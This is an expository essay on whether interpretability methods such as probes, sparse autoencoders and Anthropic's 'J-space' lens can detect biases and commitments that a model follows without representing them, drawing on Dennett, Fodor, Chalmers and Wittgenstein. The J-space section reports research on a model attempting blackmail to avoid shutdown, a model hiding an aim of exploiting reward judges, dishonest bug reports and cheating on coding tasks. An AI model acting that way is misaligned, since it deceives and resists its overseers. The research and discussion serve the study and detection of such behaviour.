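# Detecting dispositions that govern an AI model's behaviour without being explicitly represented

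## Rules that are stored, rules that are built in, and behaviour that merely fits a rule

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal states. Much of this work looks for states that represent something, such as a pattern of numbers that appears whenever the input is in Arabic. But a model can also follow a rule, make an assumption or have a bias that no internal state represents. Such tendencies are harder to find, and they matter to anyone who has to vouch for a model. If an inspector looks for a bias and finds no state that represents it, the model may be free of that bias, or the method may have been unable to detect it. Philosophers of mind were already debating in the 1970s and 1980s whether a system that follows a rule must contain a statement of that rule, and they took many of their examples from the computer programs of the time.

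### Weights, activations and dispositions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Its *weights* are numbers set during training, and they are the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they vary with the input. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, acquires its weights mostly by learning to predict the next word of a text. Given the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model uses its weights to compute activations from those words and then to predict "Paris".

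Older AI systems could store rules explicitly. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of Cyc, an expert system whose programmers supplied it with a knowledge base of facts and rules. Such a system retrieves the relevant entry as it runs, and an observer with enough access and training can read the entry too. A neural network has no such knowledge base. Its weights determine how it processes an input, and a single weight does not usually correspond to a single rule.

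Research in this field often uses probes and fine-tuning. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples, which changes its weights.

A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model that would give worse medical advice to users who mention that they are poor has that disposition before any such user writes to it, and its activations may not show it until one does. A *background commitment* is wider, because it is something a system takes for granted across all or most of what it does, and it shows in how the system treats cases. Budding describes a model that learns that medical doctors typically wear white coats, carry stethoscopes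 and are male. Such a model might never write "doctors are men", but the commitment could still affect every story and reference letter it writes about a doctor.

### The program that got its queen out early

The best-known example of a tendency that a system doesn't explicitly represent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who took it seriously could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything close to "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from computations about other things.

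Dennett told the story in a review of *The Language of Thought*, the book in which Jerry Fodor argued that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the head. On Fodor's account, organisms differ from mere mechanisms because a representation of the rules they follow helps cause their behaviour. Dennett took this to mean that nothing can be believed or learned without being explicitly represented, and he thought that impossible. He pointed out that his readers had believed for years that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, although the thought had probably never occurred to them. They had not formed the hypothesis in childhood, and they were unlikely to have worked it out from other things they knew about zebras.

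The chess story is weak evidence because it is a secondhand remark about an unnamed program, and Dennett gives none of the code. It still works as a proof of possibility, which requires only that somebody could write such a program.

In *Inexplicit Information*, Robert Cummins (1986) showed that there is more than one way for a system to be governed by something it doesn't explicitly represent. He first cautioned that what counts is which representations exist while the system runs, and that the text of the program may not reveal them. Suppose a chess program contains an instruction to set the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece whenever some condition holds, and the condition usually holds early in the game. The instruction doesn't mention the queen, but during play the system builds an explicit goal to deploy the queen. Cummins put this case aside as boring, but it is still instructive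 for detection, because a search of the program would miss that goal and an inspection of the running system would find it.

In his other cases no such goal ever appears:

- The tendency can lie in the order of operations. The program considers low-rated pieces first and goes on to higher ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring routine, which the programmer wrote with the middle and end of the game in mind, rewards aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects them and arrives at the queen much too soon.
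- It can lie partly in the opponents. The program uses weak tactics for controlling the centre, good players exploit them, and moving the queen becomes the only way to protect the knights. Against players who missed the opportunity the habit would disappear.
- It can be an instruction that the program carries out and does not represent. The code contains a line to the effect of "if it is early, deploy the queen", and the machine obeys it much as a rubber band obeys the rule "if pulled, stretch".

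Cummins concluded that even in the last case the program does not believe it should move its queen early. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can use those representations as premises in working out a move, but it cannot use the rule about the queen in that way or weigh it against evidence. Dennett, however, considered the word "thinks" justified by the predictions it allows. Finding the tendency does not require settling this disagreement. Cummins's criterion is still useful because it gives a practical meaning to the claim that a system represents something explicitly, namely that other processes in the system can use the representation.

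In "Styles of Mental Representation" (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 1983), Dennett distinguished three kinds of representation. A system represents information *explicitly* if a physical item carrying that information is in the right functional place in the system, and the system has a mechanism for reading it. It represents information *implicitly* if the information follows logically from what it represents explicitly. For example, a database that lists Paris as the capital of France, and also lists the rule that a capital lies within its country, implicitly represents that Paris is in France. *Tacit* representation is know-how that is part of the way the system works. One of Dennett's examples is an automatic lift that can switch between a workday programme and one for nights and weekends. On a Saturday the lift behaves appropriately for the weekend, although no part of it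 contains a statement that it is the weekend. Dennett thought tacit representation was basic, because a system that needed a further explicit rule for using each of its explicit rules could never begin.

Implicit information is the easiest to detect, because anyone who has found the explicit statements can in principle derive the rest. Detection is hard when there is no explicit statement to start from.

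### Three grades of having a rule

Budding, who follows the philosopher Martin Davies, divides the ground in a way that suits neural networks better. Her division yields three grades.

A system **explicitly represents** something when a distinct internal state stands for it and the rest of the system uses that state. In Budding's example, a question-answering system asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" because it retrieves a stored statement that Paris is the capital of France.

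A **tacit rule** is not explicitly represented by any internal state, but a single causal mechanism implements it in all the cases it covers. The requirement of a shared cause comes from Davies's account of tacit knowledge.

**Mere conformity.** The behaviour fits the rule, although nothing inside the model corresponds to the rule as a whole. Budding illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but they fit the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog equally well. The two rules give different answers for a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, so a picture of one would show which rule the network's answer fits. That result would still describe only behaviour, not which part of the network produced the answer or what altering that part would do.

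A system has a grade only relative to a particular rule. Cummins's program with the line about the queen has a tacit rule of early queen play. The program whose opponents draw the queen out merely conforms to that rule, though it may well have tacit rules about the centre of the board. His case of the badly ordered search falls between the two. One mechanism produces all the early queen moves, but only as a side effect of carrying out a rule about aggressive moves.

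Whether a rule counts as explicit or tacit also depends on how one defines the terms. Budding notes that one can call a rule tacit because finding it takes special tools and a good deal of interpretation. By that standard, a rule of grammar inside a language model is tacit even if researchers later locate the machinery behind it and can say exactly what it does. One could instead reserve "tacit" for structures that nobody could describe in meaningful terms even in principle, and then the same rule would count as explicit. The definitions above follow neither usage. They distinguish rules by whether the behaviour is caused by a state that other parts of the model use or by machinery that runs without one.

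### Three classifiers with the same answers

To see how the grades differ, suppose a clinic screens patients for a disease that 1% of them have. A classifier uses the evidence on each patient to estimate the probability that the patient is ill. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the patient is ill divided by its probability if the patient is healthy.

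Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the base rate, the share of patients who are ill. It is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of illness divided by the probability of health:

log-odds = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(0.01/0.99)

The second term is about −4.6 for every patient. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the first term is about 3.0 and the sum is −1.6. The odds are then 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. The patient is most likely healthy, even though the evidence is twenty times more probable in the sick than in the healthy, because the disease is so rare. The last column of the table gives the correct answers for a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, which changes the second term to about −2.2.

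| Likelihood ratio | ln(likelihood ratio) | Log-odds at a 1% base rate | Probability at 1% | Probability at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | −1.6 | 17% | 69% |
| 50 | 3.9 | −0.7 | 34% | 85% |
| 99 | 4.6 | 0 | 50% | 92% |
| 200 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 67% | 96% |

Suppose three networks receive the evidence on a patient along with a short note on how common the disease is at the clinic. During training, the note always gave 1%, and the evidence always had one of the four strengths in the table.

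Network A represents the base rate explicitly. It computes the rate from the note, and one of its activations has the value −4.6, which a later layer adds to the evidence. If the note gives a different figure, both the activation and the answer change.

Network B does not use the note. Training fixed the value −4.6 in its weights, and B adds this value to the evidence on every patient. No state in B stands for the base rate the way A's activation does, but a single mechanism applies the 1% presumption to every case, which makes the presumption a tacit rule.

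Network C merely conforms to the rule, because it has memorised the answers. It recognises which of the four kinds of evidence it has received and returns 17%, 34%, 50% or 67%. Nothing in it corresponds to −4.6, and it has no basis for answering when the evidence has any other strength.

The three networks give identical answers on ordinary inputs. Dennett imagined a similar case when he asked whether hamsters whose decisions fit Bayes' rule must have formulae of a Bayesian calculus somewhere in their controls. He disbelieved it "utterly", and B shows how he could be right, since it contains no formula yet gives exactly the answers that Bayes' rule gives at a 1% base rate. A contains only part of the formula. It represents the base rate explicitly, but it adds the base rate to the evidence without representing that step, so it has a tacit rule too.

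B's base rate is not explicitly represented, even though anyone can open the file of weights and find −4.6 in it. The software that runs the network reads that number, but no part of the network uses it as information about how common the disease is or revises it when the note changes. Cummins drew a similar distinction for chess programs, whose instructions may be stored on a disk in plain text. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, reads that text, and the chess player only executes it. B is also unusual in having a single number for the base rate. In a large network, the same fixed amount could be the joint effect of thousands of weights, with no entry of −4.6 in the file.

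The differences between A, B and C matter when the share of patients who are ill changes. Suppose it rises to 10%, the note gives the new figure, and the clinic refers everyone whose probability of being ill is above 50%. A patient whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 50 now has an 85% chance of being ill. A refers this patient, but B and C still give 34% and send the patient home. Changing −4.6 to −2.2 in B corrects every answer at once, whereas C has to relearn each answer separately.

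Someone inspecting a real model for unwanted commitments is worse off than the clinic, because nobody has told them which one quantity is worth varying. The commitment may be a presumption about doctors, or about which users deserve a careful answer. If the model resembles A, there is a state to find, and a probe might read it. If it resembles B or C, the same search could find nothing even though the presumption shapes every answer. The inspector needs to know which methods could distinguish A, B and C, whether by reading activations, testing behaviour or altering parts of the network.

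## The view that governing commitments are represented and can be read out

The inspector's job is easiest if real models resemble network A, which represents the base rate in an activation that a later layer uses. Much interpretability research proceeds as if they do, and the philosophical case for expecting this comes from Fodor, who holds that a belief is an internal state that has content and causes behaviour. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because one internal state represents that it is raining, another represents staying dry as something she wants, and together they cause the action.

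The main argument that governing commitments are represented is that behaviour is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which makes sense if both thoughts consist of the same parts. Changes of mind are systematic too. A man who learns that his usual bakery has closed stops walking there, tells a neighbour and buys his bread elsewhere. A single state that several processes use would explain why these behaviours all changed on the same morning, which would be a strange coincidence if they were separate habits.

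In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued that the contents a mind reasons about must be explicitly represented, but the rules by which it reasons may be built in. He was replying to Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early without representing a rule to do so. For Fodor, this is not a counterexample, because the habit was never one of the program's thoughts. The reply defends his theory but is little help to someone inspecting a model, since a presumption about doctors could be built into the model in the same way. The view is useful for inspection only with the further claim that the commitments worth worrying about are among the represented contents.

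### How the reading methods work

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations carry a given piece of information in a simple form. It computes

y = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer for one word of the input, W holds a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on sentences they have labelled true or false and record h for each. They adjust W and b until y is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones, leaving the model's own weights alone. Then they try the probe on held-out sentences, which played no part in the fitting. Without that test, a probe with thousands of weights could succeed by memorising its examples.

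Suppose there were only two activations, and fitting gave W = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If "Paris is in France" produces h = (1.2, 0.4), the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the usual choice of g turns into 0.82. If "Paris is in Japan" produces h = (0.1, 0.9), the total is −1.2, which becomes 0.23. W can also be drawn as an arrow in activation space. The further h lies along the arrow, the higher the probe's output and the more strongly it classifies the sentence as true, so researchers call this a *truth direction*.

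A probe finds only what somebody has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network that receives h, passes it through a very wide middle layer, and tries to reproduce h at the other end as a weighted sum of directions:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Its training penalises both the error in the copy and the total size of the f values. The second penalty pushes most of the f values to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with a few directions from a large stock. Researchers call these directions *features* and name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

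Anthropic trained such an autoencoder on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), reviews the result. The largest version had 34 million features, about a hundred of which were active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. Just under half of the features seemed to have a recognisable meaning, although Claude itself interpreted them.

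Both tools find correlations, and a model may carry information that it never uses. *Steering* tests for causation. Researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the direction's supposed meaning. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Chalmers also describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. Probes could be used to read from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe's output switched from black to white, the network chose moves suited to a board with a white piece there.

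### A complete catalogue of features

Sparse autoencoders assume that a model's activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, or features, from a very large set. The *strong feature hypothesis* adds that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. If so, researchers could find a bias by looking it up in the catalogue. Lewis Smith, who named the hypothesis, doubts it because some commitments may exist only in a system's behaviour.

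The 2024 catalogue had gaps, with features for only a little over half of London's boroughs, for example. Chalmers thinks a larger autoencoder might fill such gaps. He sees a different problem with a feature that its discoverers labelled "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered the user. People can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and the same may be true of a model. The feature could be part of an explicit goal of flattering the user, or it could accompany flattery that arises in some other way. An inspector could use it to detect flattery in either case. But the model might still have a sycophantic tendency when the feature is inactive, because the tendency might operate without the concept.

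### Chalmers and the log of thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to recover a model's *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards something that can be true or false. He argues that an inspector needs these most, and that even a perfect list of active concepts would leave them out. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole proposition is ambiguous, because a lending model that represents a certain group as often refused loans could be treating this as a fact or as a goal. To avoid a dispute about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows a generalised version of these attitudes that covers the goals and models of very simple systems, including a thermostat.

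His central proposal is *thought logging*, in which a second system would use the computational facts about a model and relevant facts about its environment to list the model's attitudes over time. In his example, a log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement held with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A log of the program in Dennett's story would contain many such entries about particular moves, but none stating that the queen should come out early, unless the logging system could infer that habit from the other entries.

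A full log of a system's attitudes is impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to *occurrent* attitudes, which are currently active and which a neural network would encode in its activations. *Dispositional* attitudes are usually inactive but can become active, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers locates these in the weights. He also considers logging the most significant attitudes, or searching for those that meet some criterion, which would let an inspector ask about dormant beliefs.

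Asking works well for the belief about Paris, because a question about France turns that belief into an activation. It works less well for network B's presumption about the base rate, which is in the weights but is never dormant, and which no question turns into an activation. This presumption doesn't fit comfortably into either of Chalmers's categories, and a log of occurrent attitudes would omit it.

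Chalmers does not require each attitude to have its own state. He thinks a network can have propositional attitudes even if it is not built around them and has no language of thought. He also rules out a feature for every proposition, and expects models to combine features for concepts instead. In one experiment he discusses, Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained probes for names and for countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". For an attitude spread more widely through a network, a logger would need a theory of what gives internal states their content, and Chalmers says nobody has a complete one. Some theories hold that a state represents what it carries information about, and others that it represents what the system uses it for. Philosophers increasingly appeal to both. Probes rely on the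 information a state carries, while steering experiments test how the system uses that state.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein make a related argument in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They hold that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act on them. They argue that language models have the representations by the standards of several philosophical theories, including informational and causal ones, but find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. On their view, finding representations in a model would therefore not be enough to show that it has beliefs and desires.

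### Four standards for a belief, and the search for a truth direction

If a model internally marked sentences as true or false and relied on those marks, a single method could read out its beliefs on any subject. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards that such marks would have to meet, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

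The first is *accuracy*. On questions where the model should know the answer, the marking should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But on any convenient set of test sentences, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. In an early example, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes that sorted true from false statements very well, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance.

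*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with each other. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its mark. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model would mark exactly one of the two as true. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) built a method around this idea, and it too failed when Levinstein and Herrmann reworded sentences using negation. Coherence alone also doesn't show that the marks track truth, because marks for "most Westerners believe this" can be just as coherent.

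Later results are better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, generalised to negated sentences on four topics but barely to those on a fifth, general facts. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". Accuracy was higher for the more capable models in the study, so weaker models, as well as the methods, may have contributed to the early failure.

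The evidence is weaker on *uniformity*, the standard that the same way of reading should work whether the subject is cities, numbers or people. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions and in later layers for reasoning, and that probe performance also varies with difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein could accept the variation across layers, because they allow that beliefs might sit at different layers and still count as uniform if researchers have a general theory of where to look. Poulis and colleagues also found that instructing the model to judge correctness changed the geometry of the directions and how well the probes generalised, which is harder to reconcile with uniformity. A reading taken under one instruction may not describe how the model treats the same sentence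 under another.

The last standard, *use*, requires the model to rely on the marking when it generates text. This separates a belief from information that is merely present. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If researchers push the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity and the model recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper", the marking was functioning as a belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) ran a simpler test of this kind, altering supposed truth directions and checking whether the model still labelled statements correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein note that broader tests are hard to design because nobody knows the overall procedure a language model uses to turn its beliefs into text.

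Even a truth direction that met all four standards would show only how a model classes the sentences an inspector supplies. It could show that the model classes "all doctors are men" as false, but not whether the model writes about doctors accordingly.

### Internal states that a model can put into words

The most extensive recent evidence for the view comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on two other Claude models.

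Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from a small nudge to the activations at some layer ℓ. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final one, from which the model computes a score for every word it might produce next. A Jacobian is the table of these effects, showing how fast each number in the final layer changes with each number in layer ℓ. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions in each text:

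J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's final scoring step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging across texts removes the activation's effects that are specific to one text and leaves its general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. The *J-space* is the part of the activations that a small number of word directions can account for, usually no more than 25 at once.

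Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider, but "spider" appears in the J-space in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps led Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that matched the new intermediate in 70% of cases.

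The researchers also tested whether the J-space was responsible. They built a probe for each hidden step without using the lens and split its direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from indirectly altering the J-space.

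Another experiment closely parallels Fodor's argument from systematic behaviour. Exchanging France for China in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same method produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a stronger swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only faintly present in the J-space. The edited activation depends on the input and several different operations use it, as explicit representation requires. The coordinated change alone would not prove explicit representation, since correcting the one number in network B would also correct all its answers.

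A country or a spider is a passing topic, and the inspector is after something more lasting. Three of the experiments come closer to that:

- In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early on. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but after the researchers removed the directions for such words it did so in 13. An assumption that the situation was a test had been restraining it.
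- The researchers examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the automated judges used during training, and to hide this aim. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-space even when the question was what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim.
- The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. It then became more honest in tests without interruptions, and its average dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for ethical words raised the score to 0.22 and left the original model's score unchanged.

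These results strongly support the view, because two of the three show that a general orientation acts through states that researchers can read and remove. The hidden-aim experiment shows that the aim is represented, but it did not test whether the model uses that representation. Another case shows why this matters. A model was trained on documents describing cheating on coding tasks, and at a later stage it learned to cheat in this way itself. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common in its J-space before that later stage, so they may have reflected what the model had read as much as what it was disposed to do.

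Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own models. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, asked the team questions. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study changed partly in response. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic announces a public version of the core methods so that others can try them on open models.

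### What runs outside the verbalizable part

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. To find out what happens in the rest, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several tasks that depended on the same piece of information, then swapped that information in the J-space. One set of tasks used passages in a language the text never named, and another used passages with lines of a fixed width.

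| Task | Is the information in the J-space? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Yes | Answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo replaces García Márquez |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | None, continues in Spanish |
| State how many characters a line has | Yes | 46 becomes 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F becomes S |
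| Continue the text and break the line at the right width | No | None |

The model responds to the language and the line width in every row, but it relies on the J-space only when it has to report that information or use it in a new way. Removing the most active J-space contents had a similar effect. Under the heaviest removal, performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, while the model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before.

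A model can represent a concept that lies outside the J-space. The lens has directions only for concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token, so it can miss a concept that takes several words. Other methods have found internal states that track the length of a line. A defender of the view can therefore argue that the line-breaking rule uses an explicit representation that has no corresponding word.

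In other cases the evidence for representation is weaker. When asked to continue a passage set in the past, the model used the right tense, although "past" never appeared in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the property was "represented and in use" because the predictions respected it. This assumes the point in dispute, that a model must represent a property for its outputs to respect it. Networks B and C also give correct answers, though neither has an activation that stands for the base rate. The correct tense shows that something in the model produces the pattern, but identifying it would require an intervention outside the J-space.

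The researchers are cautious about safety for a related reason. They warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic and bypass the J-space if training reinforces it often enough, and they cannot predict which computations will pass through the J-space. A model would learn a habit of writing about doctors as men from the same enormous body of ordinary text that taught it to continue a Spanish passage in Spanish, so there is some reason to expect that habit to be automatic too.

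## The view that some commitments exist only in what a system does

Claude continued a passage in the past tense, although "past" never appeared among the contents it could put into words. This would not surprise some philosophers, who hold that any system that follows rules must follow some of them without representing them, and that such a commitment consists in how the system acts. If they are right, there is no state representing the commitment for an inspector to find.

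### The regress of rules

The oldest argument for this view concerns logic. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a Tortoise who accepts two premises about a triangle:

(A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
(B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise grants A and B but does not yet grant that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore asks him to grant a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C too but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and after that (E). When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

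However many premises Achilles adds, somebody still has to draw the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch later took the lesson to be that learning to infer means learning to do something. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody replied to Carroll's paper in his lifetime.

Gilbert Ryle extended the argument from logic to intelligent action in "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1946) and *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then acting on it. On that view, a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook. But a chef can also choose a recipe well or badly, so he would first need to consider a rule for choosing recipes, and another for applying that rule, and so on.

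Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. He continues it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and thinks he is going on in the same way. His teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. In §201 Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that this grasp shows in what we call following the rule or going against it in actual cases.

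The shared argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a system can apply a rule only by consulting a statement of it.
2. The statement does nothing by itself, so the system has to apply it to the case at hand.
3. The system can do this correctly or incorrectly, so there is a further rule for applying the statement.
4. By the first step, the system must consult a statement of this further rule, and then apply that statement as well.
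5. The system would have to complete an endless series of consultations before it could apply any rule.

Systems do apply rules, so the supposition in the first step is false.

Fodor answered this in "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968). He imagined a little man in the head who, when his owner wants to tie his shoes, takes down a book on the subject and calls out the instructions. Each instruction breaks down into simpler ones until only elementary operations remain. The nervous system performs those directly, so the series of consultations ends. Similarly, a computer's processor is built to add two numbers when it receives the instruction to add, and does not look up how.

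This saves Fodor's theory from the regress, but it concedes that a system follows some rules that it does not represent. He could accept this because he took the built-in operations to be simple, well below the level of belief, but his reply does not guarantee that they are. A neural network's processor only multiplies and adds, but training determines what those operations together compute, and the network uses its weights without any instructions for doing so. Network B's presumption of a 1% base rate is built in this way.

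The regress argument proves that some rules must go unstated, but the best candidates are very general ones, such as the rule for moving from premises to a conclusion. The argument gives no reason to think that a presumption about doctors must also go unstated.

### Hinge commitments

Wittgenstein's last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*, come closer to describing such presumptions. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who claimed to know truisms such as "here is a hand" and "the earth existed long before I was born". A historian who doubts the date on a medieval charter can compare it with other documents. She does not check whether the earth existed in the Middle Ages, and no document could settle the matter, because anything that made her doubt it would also make her doubt the documents. Wittgenstein compared these certainties to the hinges that must stay put if a door is to turn. A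 *hinge commitment* is a certainty that people rely on in inquiry but did not reach by inquiry. He denied that people settle for assuming such things because they cannot investigate everything.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a hinge is. *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024) is a joint introduction to the subject by Danièle Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, who differ on whether hinges are propositions. Moyal-Sharrock thinks a hinge is a way of acting rather than a proposition. One can put it into words, as one can with a rule of grammar, but the sentence is neither true nor false. For example, a parent who says "I'll go feed the baby" relies on the certainty that human babies cannot feed themselves. Most parents never find this out or state it, but they show it when they get up to fetch the milk. Some hinges are conventions, while others are natural or come from upbringing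 and repeated exposure.

Duncan Pritchard thinks that hinge commitments do have propositions as their content, although the certainty is primitive and no reasons support it. Each one expresses a more general certainty that one's view of the world is not fundamentally wrong. A person can have that general certainty without ever having put it into words. The propositions that express it vary with the circumstances. People normally have a hinge commitment that they have hands, but someone who wakes up in hospital after a serious car crash can sensibly wonder whether they still do, and look.

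The disagreement affects what an inspector could learn from a truth probe. On Pritchard's account, it at least makes sense to write down a suspected hinge and test how the model stands towards it, provided the inspector repeats the test in different circumstances. On Moyal-Sharrock's account, the written sentence describes a practice from outside, so a probe of how the model classifies "human babies cannot feed themselves" would measure something other than the hinge.

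In *Farewell to Hinge Propositions*, Schroeder (2024) rejects the idea that particular propositions play this role. He argues that Moore's truisms are ordinary empirical claims, which could turn out to be false despite being certain. In his view, the standards of rationality that make people count such claims as certain in normal circumstances are fundamental. He also points out that other passages in Wittgenstein support the opposite of each main claim commentators have made about hinges.

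If Schroeder is right, an inspector should look for standards rather than list suspected hinge propositions. One example would be how much evidence a model needs before it accepts that a character in a story is a woman and a surgeon. But his objection does not undermine the case for unstated commitments. Standards have to be applied, so the regress argument covers them too, and at least some must work without being consulted.

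### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Other philosophers apply a similar thought to belief in general. According to *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to have the right dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe several versions in *AI Wellbeing*. For Robert Stalnaker, believing that P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus similarly defines it as being disposed to act as if P were the case, given one's desires, needs and external circumstances. Neither definition mentions an internal state that stands for P. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that, on these accounts, even a simple agent trained by reward could count as having beliefs.

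Both definitions make belief depend on desire. Someone who stays off a frozen lake may believe the ice is thin, or may not want to cross. Similarly, a model that writes doctors as men may be acting as if doctors are men, or as if its readers expect them to be. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to vary what the model is trying to do, for example by asking for a story and then for an accurate estimate of how many doctors are women.

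On Eric Schwitzgebel's view, believing that P involves dispositions to think and feel in certain ways as well as to behave in them. For example, a believer would be surprised to discover that P is false. A creature with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline case. Suppose a model, when asked, denies that doctors are usually men, but writes them as men in every story. Schwitzgebel's account allows that the question of what the model really believes may have no answer beyond this mixed pattern. If so, the inspector should describe the pattern and stop looking for a hidden belief.

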